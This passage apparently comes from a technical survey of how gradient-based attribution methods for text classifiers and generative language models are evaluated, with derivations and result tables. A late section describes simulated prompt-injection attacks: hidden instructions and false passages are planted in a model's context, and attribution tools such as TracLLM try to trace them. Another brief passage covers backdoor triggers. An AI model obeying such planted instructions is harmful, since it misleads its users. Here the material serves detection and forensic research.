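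The other was the inclusion of black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit. IG with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network, so the two maps necessarily agree on most of the image. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

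When they left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation settled at about 0.4. They got almost the same correlation, 0.424, when they multiplied each image by two unrelated random vectors and compared the products. The remaining similarity therefore came from the input, which both products share.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose that the gradient $g_i$ for token $i$ is pure noise, with independent components of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient-times-input score is

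$$x_i \cdot g_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,g_{ik}$$

where $k$ runs over the numbers in the embedding. Its mean is 0. Because the components are independent, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_i \cdot g_i) = \sum_k x_{ik}^2\,\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert x_i \rVert^2$$

The standard deviation is $\sigma \lVert x_i \rVert$, so tokens with long embeddings tend to get large scores whatever the model has learned. For three tokens with embeddings of length 3, 1 and 1, and normally distributed noise:

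| | Length 3 | Length 1 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | $3\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ |
| Average absolute score | $2.39\sigma$ | $0.80\sigma$ | $0.80\sigma$ |
| Chance of the largest absolute score | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Chance of the highest signed score | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Chance of the largest gradient norm | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Two unrelated random models would agree on the token with the largest absolute score about 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all the embeddings had the same length. With signed scores, the long embedding ranks last as often as first, so the scores of two random models are uncorrelated on average. The gradient norm doesn't involve the embedding's length. For IG, the length that matters is that of $x_i - b_i$, the distance from the baseline, if the averaged gradient also behaves like noise.

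The effect is strongest for the L2 form of gradient-times-input, in which positive and negative products can't cancel. With hundreds of entries, the noise averages out and the score is close to $\sigma \lVert x_i \rVert$, typically varying by less than 3% for 768 entries of equal size. On a random model, this form would therefore rank tokens almost exactly by embedding length. It also won Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, in which embedding length alone came second.

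Real networks do not fully satisfy the assumptions. BERT and RoBERTa normalize the embeddings in their first layer, so embeddings with larger norms tend to have smaller gradients, which offsets some of the effect.

### IG on BERT, with and without the input

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested whether the image results carry over to text. They compared IG with the averaged gradient alone, without the multiplication by $x_i - b_i$. They randomized the weights of the image classifier Inception and a BERT sentiment classifier from the output layer down, repeating every stage ten times.

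On the image classifier, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. On BERT, the median cosine similarity was close to zero for both versions. Randomizing the classification layer was enough to make the scores for "it is such a fantastic movie" look arbitrary. Training on shuffled labels also changed them.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues trace the difference to how testers reduce each token's vector to one number. An image attribution keeps a score for each pixel, but a text attribution sums hundreds of products per token, and positive and negative products cancel.

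The derivation above shows that this explanation is only partly correct. Cancellation makes the sign of the sum unpredictable, but the sum's typical size still grows with the length of the embedding. Cosine similarity uses signed scores, so it would be close to zero on average even if the sizes depended on embedding length alone. The experiment shows that IG's signed scores on BERT depend on the weights, but it can't show that a ranking by absolute value does.

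The samples were also small. Most of the results are for one sentence, with a check on ten sentences. The rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of seven tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.4, which may be why the correlations varied more for text than for images.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that infidelity, which they computed from small changes to the input, stayed low or fell as they randomized BERT. For the example sentence, it fell from 0.75 to about $10^{-14}$. They read this as a sign that the explanations were more trustworthy, but a more likely reason is that the randomized model's output hardly responded to the input changes and was therefore easy to predict.

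### Four encoders with new classification heads

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of the text experiments in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, short film reviews, long film reviews, and biographies labeled by profession. Each classifier averaged the encoder's output over the tokens and passed the result to a small classification head.

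They compared each trained classifier with two others. One had the same design and training data but a head trained from different initial weights, and it made the same prediction as the original on 88 to 98% of the texts. The other, which they call untrained, was the original classifier with the weights in its head replaced by random ones.

They took the top-scored quarter of the tokens from each model and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. Two unrelated selections would score about 14%. The table gives percentages averaged over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. Gradient-based scores are L2 norms. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates each token's contribution from many texts with tokens removed.

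| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| IG | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Faithful attributions should presumably be more similar between two trained models than between a trained model and one with random weights. Gradient attributions showed no such difference. Zafar and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can fail both comparisons.

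But the "untrained" models had learned a great deal, because they kept the trained classifier's encoder and only their heads were random. On the short film reviews, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, BERT with a random head scored 21% and the smaller RoBERTa 80%. Reversing every one of BERT's answers would raise its accuracy to 79%. The encoders had evidently separated positive from negative reviews, and the random head assigned labels to the two groups, sometimes the wrong way round.

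The design of the classifier also makes the gradient's result unsurprising. Let $\bar h$ be the averaged encoder output and $v$ the derivative of the final output with respect to it. The gradient for token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = J_i^{\top} v, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial \bar h}{\partial x_i}$$

The head affects only $v$, which is the same for every token. If the components of $v$ are independent with variance $s^2$, the expected squared norm of the gradient is $s^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$, which depends only on the encoder. A token that strongly affects the encoder's output therefore tends to have a large gradient norm under any head.

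KernelSHAP's overlap may be lower partly because its scores are signed, and a head that reverses the labels also reverses which words support a prediction. The comparison doesn't show that KernelSHAP is more faithful than the gradient.

The differences between the two trained models are also ambiguous. Zafar and colleagues call such models almost functionally equivalent, but they may rely on different words, and faithful attributions would then have to differ. (Hase, Xie and Bansal raised a separate concern about seeds, which is that they affect outputs on erased text.)

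### Erasure on a random head

Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens in order of score, highest first, and measured how many they had to replace before the predicted class changed. The table gives the percentage of tokens replaced for BERT on short film reviews, and a lower percentage is better.

| Ranking | Trained model | Random head |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61 | 49 |
| Gradient | 50 | 42 |
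| IG | 38 | 43 |
| KernelSHAP | 22 | 26 |

They count it as a failure that attributions beat random scores even on the model with the random head. This seems mistaken, because a randomized model still computes something from its input, and a faithful attribution should identify the tokens that affect the result. The gradient beat random scores in 15 of the 16 combinations, which is, if anything, evidence in its favor. In one of those 15, its lead was only one point because the predicted class almost never changed.

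Their practical advice still holds, because a good erasure score doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful. IG beat random scores by 23 points on the trained model and 6 on the random head, while the gradient beat them by 11 and 7. Randomizing the head therefore removed most of IG's lead but less than half of the gradient's.

Replacing the gradient norm with signed gradient-times-input raised the percentage for the trained BERT model from 50 to 62, about the same as for random scores. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later found the same weakness in RoBERTa.

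### What noise gets right

An attribution method that outputs new random scores every time passes any check that only requires scores to change when the model's weights are randomized. Its scores for the original and randomized models have a correlation close to zero, but they contain no information about either model. Passing is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

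Researchers have nevertheless presented passing these checks as a merit. *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (2022) does so for a new method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input to use the gradients of all the class logits and set some features to zero. The modified maps pass, which shows that they change when the weights are randomized but not that they are more accurate.

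The check is more useful for catching attributions that ignore the model. Scores from a fixed list of sentiment words could do well under ROAR, but they would stay the same after randomization. So would scores based on embedding length, as long as the tester did not randomize the embeddings.

Pham and colleagues randomized BERT's last classification layer and compared leave-one-out with Marg, which replaces a word with likely words for its position. Marg's scores changed sign less often than leave-one-out's, and their sizes changed about 1.5 times less. In the datasets tested, BERT could guess the missing word in roughly half to two thirds of cases, so Marg often replaced a word mostly with itself. This has little effect on any classifier, so predictable words got low scores whether or not the classifier relied on them.

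### Why a faithful attribution may stay similar

A high similarity can also come from the randomization itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between erasure and weight randomization tests. For the erasure test, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient-times-input and IG, but guided backpropagation does much worse than all three in weight randomization.

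They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they score well for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

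The other reason is that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of its behavior intact. If the lower layers discard part of the input, the layers above can't respond to it. In BERT, for example, an attention mask hides the padding that fills out short texts, so a faithful attribution gives padding a score of zero with any classification head. Skip connections also preserve behavior, because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of an image network with skip connections, the network's logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Transformers, too, have skip connections around every layer.

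Strong activations also tend to persist. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is three times as active as the other. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the other group's contribution exceeds it only about 10% of the time.

The same arithmetic that gave long embeddings large scores changes how that result should be read. Suppose a model's output is the sum of $x_i \cdot g_i$ over all tokens, with random $g_i$. Setting a token's embedding to zero lowers the output by exactly $x_i \cdot g_i$, so gradient-times-input is perfectly faithful. A token with an unusually long embedding will usually have the largest effect, so two random models of this kind will often have the same top token. The check therefore can't distinguish an attribution that ignores the model from a faithful attribution of two models in which the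 same tokens tend to matter. An erasure test on the randomized model can, because faithful scores should still predict how that model's output changes when tokens are erased.

Binder and colleagues accept Adebayo and colleagues' premise that changing a model should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by how much the explanations change. They recommend using the check only to establish whether randomization has any effect on the explanations. They also acknowledge that erasure has its own problems, including unnatural inputs.

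### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the data used in these checks. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network relies on it and a random network also responds to it. The two networks' saliency maps may therefore both be correct even if they are similar.

They formalize this by treating the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. To address this, they compare the trained and random networks over several tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. The network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation passed because it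 highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

This disproves the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The method is still unsafe for ordinary images, where a developer would see nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld support their case with example maps instead of similarity scores, although Adebayo and colleagues set out to replace the practice of judging maps by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the check may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass it when the task is suitable.

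Film reviews have the same problem. In "it is such a fantastic movie", almost any model that responds to content words will respond to "fantastic". A text with two topics, only one of which determines the label, would be a better test.

### Two attempts at repair

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage that noisy attributions have in this test. Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) randomizes the network from the input upward and averages each attribution over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the models. Averaging strongly increased the similarity scores of gradient-based methods but hardly affected guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument.

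Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much the complexity of the attribution rises when every layer is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the attributions for the original and randomized models, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of an attribution's values. Noise drawn separately for each model has about the same entropy both times, so it scores close to zero. With this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, which reverses the original result.

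The repair is only partial. LRP, SmoothGrad and another method sometimes ranked slightly below random attributions. The histogram also does not record which pixel or token received which score, so an attribution that gave the right scores to the wrong tokens would get the same result as a correct one. Hedström and colleagues found that all the methods they tested responded to randomization to some degree, and that none was consistently best. They advise against judging a method by any single measure.

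The original check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer and reports low rank correlations after randomization. *Playing the network backward* (2026), also on images, randomizes all layers. It omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism but keeps the rank correlation of absolute scores, a measure on which newly drawn random noise would also do well.

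## Planted shortcuts as a known answer

Bastings and colleagues plant artificial tokens that determine the label, so that the model learns to rely on them. A faithful attribution should then rank those tokens first, which gives the test a known answer that erasure tests and randomization checks lack. They avoid erasure because earlier studies had used substitutes for the correct answer, such as changes in predicted probability and human reasoning, and had disagreed about which methods to recommend. Their test removes no tokens, and the model has already seen texts with the planted tokens in training.

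Real classifiers learn similar shortcuts. A sentiment classifier may ignore the rest of a film review that contains "7 out of 10", and toxicity detectors often treat words for social groups as signs of abuse.

### Building and checking the shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one artificial token marks class 0 and another marks class 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third artificial token is also in the text.
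- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label. If the tokens are "zeroa" and "onea", then "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0.

They sampled texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match. Adding these texts to the original data made it 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one token alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not be enough to predict the label.

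They did this for short film-review passages (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. They trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each version. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

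These checks show that the models use the shortcut, but not that they use both tokens of a pair. Every token-in-context test text contains the third token, so a model that ignored it would also score 100%. An ordered-pair model that responded only to the first artificial token would score 100% too. The ordinary training texts with one token discourage both behaviors, but the paper does not report accuracy on such texts.

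The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one or two). For a set of texts $D$,

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

The first measure is the average share of the top $k$ places that shortcut tokens occupy. The second, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all of them.

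### What each variant found

The tables give precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The IG scores are for the logit and use 1,000 steps where the step count changes the results. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts.

| BERT | SST2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
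| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
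| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

| LSTM | SST2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
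| LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| Random | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 |

For BERT, the L2 gradient scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations, and the L1 norm did equally well. Averaging the gradient's entries instead gave 0.34 to 0.46 across the logit and probability versions. IG with a mask baseline matched the L2 gradient on one combination and scored much lower on the others.

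For the LSTM, gradient-times-input ranked the single token first in every dataset, while the L2 gradient scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six two-token combinations. The L2 gradient probably ranked one token of each pair near the top and missed the other. Gradient-times-input and IG often ranked both tokens at the top, which suggests that the LSTM used both and that the L2 gradient was wrong to miss one.

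For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, the L2 gradient usually ranked the planted token near the top, even when it wasn't first. The token's mean rank was 2, so the method's score of 0.37 understates how well it did.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

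The choice between logits and probabilities mattered only for IG. With a mask baseline on BERT, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision for single tokens from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.70 to 0.28 on the comments. The chain rule explains why the other methods hardly changed. If $p = \sigma(f)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

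At the actual input, $p(1-p)$ is the same positive number for every token, so it cannot change the ranking. IG adds up derivatives from many points, and $p(1-p)$ varies between them, so points where $p$ is near 0.5 get the most weight and points where $p$ is near 0 or 1 get almost none.

Raising the number of IG steps from 100 to 1,000 changed precision by at most 0.03 for the LSTM. For BERT, it made a clear difference only for the token-in-context shortcut, when IG used a mask baseline and probabilities.

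### Right token, wrong end of the ranking

The mean ranks show that gradient-times-input placed the planted token in BERT either first or close to last, rather than simply overlooking it. On IMDB, it ranked the single token first in 59% of texts, but the mean rank was 106, so the rank must have averaged about 257 in the other 41%. IMDB texts average about 240 tokens, judging by the random ordering's mean rank of 120 with the LSTM, and are somewhat longer in BERT, which splits some words into several tokens. The same calculation for SST2 gives an average rank of about 24 in the remaining texts, which have little more than 20 tokens.

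Gradient-times-input must have given the token a large score, often with the wrong sign. Ranking by absolute value would probably have put the token first in most texts. The name "eastwood" may be another case, since the gradient and gradient-times-input placed it at opposite ends of the ranking. The averaged gradient shows nearly the same pattern.

Layer normalization may explain the results of both methods. BERT's first layer, like RoBERTa's, normalizes its input vectors, so scaling them doesn't change the output and the sign of gradient-times-input carries little information. Normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before dividing by their standard deviation, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect either. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient through this operation, and its formula contains two projections that cancel these two kinds of change.

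The averaged gradient measures the effect of adding the same number to every entry, so in exact arithmetic it is zero for every token. The computed value is therefore mostly rounding error. These errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but their signs may be meaningless. The L2 norm isn't affected by this cancellation.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues blame on averaging the gradient's entries. Hase, Xie and Bansal sum the entries for BERT, which has the same defect because a sum is the average multiplied by the number of entries.

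### Why zero-baseline IG matched gradient-times-input

In BERT, IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient-times-input on all nine combinations, and their mean ranks differed by at most 1. Bastings and colleagues report the match without explaining it. The derivation below explains it, assuming that the scaled embeddings enter layer normalization directly, with no unscaled position vector added first.

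Normalization then cancels the scaling, so for any $\alpha > 0$,

$$f(\alpha x) = f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient at $\alpha x$ is thus $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$. With $m$ steps, at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, the IG score becomes

$$x_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{k}\right) x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

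The factor in brackets is 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so the tokens rank in the same order as under gradient-times-input.

The derivation also predicts that logits and probabilities give the same ranking, because the output, and therefore $p(1-p)$, is constant along the path. As predicted, precision for zero-baseline IG on BERT was identical for both. For the LSTM, which has no such normalization, precision on the SST2 ordered pair fell from 0.83 with logits to 0.68 with probabilities.

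But the assumption proves too much. If scaling a token's vector has no effect, then $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$ is zero, and so are all the IG scores. Real programs avoid this because they add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance before dividing, to prevent division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that normalization reduces the total gradient-times-input score by the factor

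$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}$$

which is close to zero when $\epsilon$ is small. The remainder grows roughly as $1/\alpha^3$ along the path instead of $1/\alpha$, as long as $\epsilon$ is far smaller than the variance of the scaled vector. That is still one common factor for all tokens, so the rankings should match, unless rounding errors swamp the remainder. Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, which prevents the collapse.

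The flat path also breaks completeness in practice. The exact IG scores add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, but here nearly all of that change happens before the first step away from zero, even with 1,000 steps, so the computed scores miss it. A developer can detect the problem by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a related result, that zero-baseline IG equals gradient-times-input divided by $k$ for networks in which $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ with $k \ge 1$. The theorem excludes the BERT case, which corresponds to $k = 0$.

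Whether integrated gradients (IG) matches gradient-times-input depends on which vectors the program scales. When Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa by retraining, the two methods scored differently, presumably because their IG path did not scale the position vectors.

Zero baselines also cause problems in generative models. *Jacobian Scopes* compares one of its own attributions with a version averaged along a path from zero. The averaged version gave too much weight to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the prediction. The paper attributes this to inputs near the start of the path, which are almost indistinguishable from an empty input. Gradients that grow as $1/\alpha$ could make this worse, because those inputs would then have the most weight in the average.

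### Does it carry over to ordinary text?

Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but they object that a model may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on texts without one. The test would then show only that an attribution can find known shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues accept a limited scope because their intended user is a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a simple lexical shortcut. In a 2022 blog post about the work, coauthors Katja Filippova and Sebastian Ebert recommend the L2 gradient for checking BERT classifiers that read a single text. They advise repeating the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or on overlap between two texts.

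The results on ordinary text support Madsen and colleagues' caution. On complete film reviews sentences, Zhou and Shah found that IG had much better comprehensiveness than the gradient norm with RoBERTa, whereas the order was reversed for planted tokens in BERT. The models and IG settings differed, but the tasks did too. A planted token determines the label by itself, while the sentiment of a review usually depends on many words, some of which count against the prediction. The gradient norm can't distinguish those words from the supporting ones, but this hardly affects its score when a single token decides the label.

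Gradient norms in BERT may also overstate the importance of the planted tokens. According to *Observable Propagation*, the gradient through layer normalization is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the input vector. New vocabulary entries often start as short random vectors, and if they stay short during training, they will have large gradient norms even where the model does not rely on them. Bastings and colleagues do not report the lengths of these vectors.

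The ordinary texts in their data that contain one artificial token with no effect on the label could serve as a control. If the L2 gradient also ranked that token first, its precision of 0.99 would partly reflect the novelty of artificial tokens. The reported measures can't show this because they count only how often an attribution finds a shortcut, not how often it produces a false positive.

In debugging, the harder problem is that developers do not know which token to look for. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models that verifiably relied on a planted signal. They found the explanation methods ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance. With text, a developer will notice "zeroa" at the top of a ranking, but may not suspect an actor's name in a film review.

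Looking at many texts together could help reveal shortcuts. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) combine scores across a whole dataset, because patterns are hard to see in single examples and checking highlights one text at a time is tedious. A name that ranks high in hundreds of reviews is much more suspicious than one that ranks high in a single review.

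### Planted text in generative models

Recent work on generative models plants whole passages rather than single tokens. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) simulate two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, they pick five random places in a document of 10,000 to 18,000 words and insert at each an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. In the other, they add five false passages per question to the database that supplies the model's 50 source texts. The attribution method then has to trace the wrong answer back to the planted passages.

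Their gradient score takes the L1 norm for each token and sums them within each passage. For each attack, the table gives the range of precision across three datasets. ContextCite is a version of LIME for passages, and TracLLM repeatedly scores groups of passages and discards the weakest groups.

| Method | Hidden instructions | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Removing one passage | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
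| Keeping one passage | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 |

The gradient did little better than chance. The documents contain roughly 100 to 180 passages of 100 words, and at least five of those passages include the instruction, so random guessing would be right about 3 to 6% of the time. For the false passages, chance is about 10%, and the gradient was clearly above it on only one of the three datasets.

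The tests differ in more than the model, so this result may not contradict the 0.99 for BERT. The hidden instruction often fills only a small part of its 100-word passage, so the other words may contribute most of the summed gradient norm even if the instruction's tokens have the largest gradients. Wang and colleagues did not test gradient-times-input or IG. Their experiment is good evidence against summing gradient norms over long passages, but weaker evidence about ranking individual tokens.

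The known answer is also less certain here, because each planted passage can usually produce the wrong answer alone and the model may have relied on only some of them. This redundancy, like that of "great" and "liked" in a review, explains why removing one passage works so badly and keeping only one works so well.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test for a method based on attention weights. The method averages the highest weights in each passage over random subsets of the context, so that redundant passages compete less for attention. On the multi-step question dataset HotpotQA, the method's precision was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. The paper does not use gradients, citing the earlier results as evidence that they are too noisy.

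*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors in generative models, where a planted trigger in the prompt changes the output, for example by making the model respond in French. It ranks internal features instead of input tokens, multiplying each feature's activation by its gradient to estimate, with little compute, the effect of removing it. In late layers, a feature can score high because it helps produce the French words, even though changing it does not control the trigger. Knowing the planted trigger is therefore not enough to identify the internal features responsible, and the paper checks the gradient scores by intervening on the features directly.

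## Erasure tests on generative language models

A generative model generates one token at a time, and each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary. Any gradient score that explains a classifier's prediction can therefore explain one generated token. But a response usually contains many tokens, so a tester has to decide which change in the response counts as an effect of erasure.

### What to measure when the output is a text

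One option is to keep the model's original response fixed and measure how probable it remains after parts of the prompt are gone. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the log-probability is a sum over steps:

$$\log P(r \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes a prompt with a short passage on the Cassini space probe, which NASA launched in 1997, and a question about the launch date. Suppose a model responds "NASA launched Cassini in 1997", and count each word as one token. If erasing the year from the passage lowers the probability of "1997" by 0.8 and leaves the other four words about as likely as before, the average fall per token is only about 0.16. In a longer response, the average would be even smaller.

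*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) proposes an attribution method for generative models. On a dataset where a single word matters, Zhao and Shan tested only the target word. For longer responses, they measured the effect of erasure at every fifth token and averaged the results. This saves computation but can miss the one token that depends on the erased evidence.

The other option is to let the model write a new response to the altered prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, define sufficiency and comprehensiveness in this way. Let $x_S$ be the prompt sentences that the attribution selects, $y_T$ the part of the response to be explained, and $F$ a measure of how well the new text retains $y_T$. Then

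$$S = F\bigl(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\bigr), \qquad C = F\bigl(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\bigr), \qquad \text{gap} = S - C$$

Sufficiency $S$ should be high and comprehensiveness $C$ low, the reverse of ERASER's convention. This test works on closed models that return only text, and it detects changes that a user would notice.

However, the gap depends on how much of the prompt the attribution selects. Rezaee and colleagues select every sentence with a positive score. Gradient norms are positive for nearly every token, so this rule would select the whole prompt. $S$ would then describe the response to the full prompt and $C$ the response to an empty one, which would produce a large gap even though the attribution had not distinguished between sentences. The gradient methods in their study, gradient-times-input and GradientSHAP (a relative of IG that averages gradients between a baseline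 and the input), can give negative scores, but a method that gives more sentences positive scores still has an advantage unless the tester fixes the number of sentences selected.

Erasure can change the form of a response instead of its content. In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) told models to classify reviews with the single word "Positive" or "Negative". For Llama, they had to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn to the prompt, because otherwise the model sometimes didn't follow the required format, which could distort deletion tests. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, labels such as "Question" and "Sentence" received some of the highest scores. Such tokens can strongly affect what the model writes without being evidence for its answer.

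### Influence that passes through the response

A generated token depends on both the prompt and the response so far. If a model works through a calculation before answering, the final number may depend directly on the line above it and only indirectly on the figures in the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual procedure misses this. It computes a score from each prompt token to each generated token of interest, adds up the scores, and discards the influence of generated tokens on one another. Their remedy, CAGE, records all of these scores in a matrix $A$. It sets negative scores to zero, scales each row to add up to 1, and then sums the influence along every path:

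$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

For example, suppose 80% of the influence on the first generated token comes from prompt token 1 and 20% from prompt token 2. For the second generated token, 80% comes from the first generated token and 10% from each prompt token. The usual procedure gives each prompt token a score of 0.1 for the second generated token. CAGE gives prompt token 1 a score of $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74$ and prompt token 2 a score of $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.26$.

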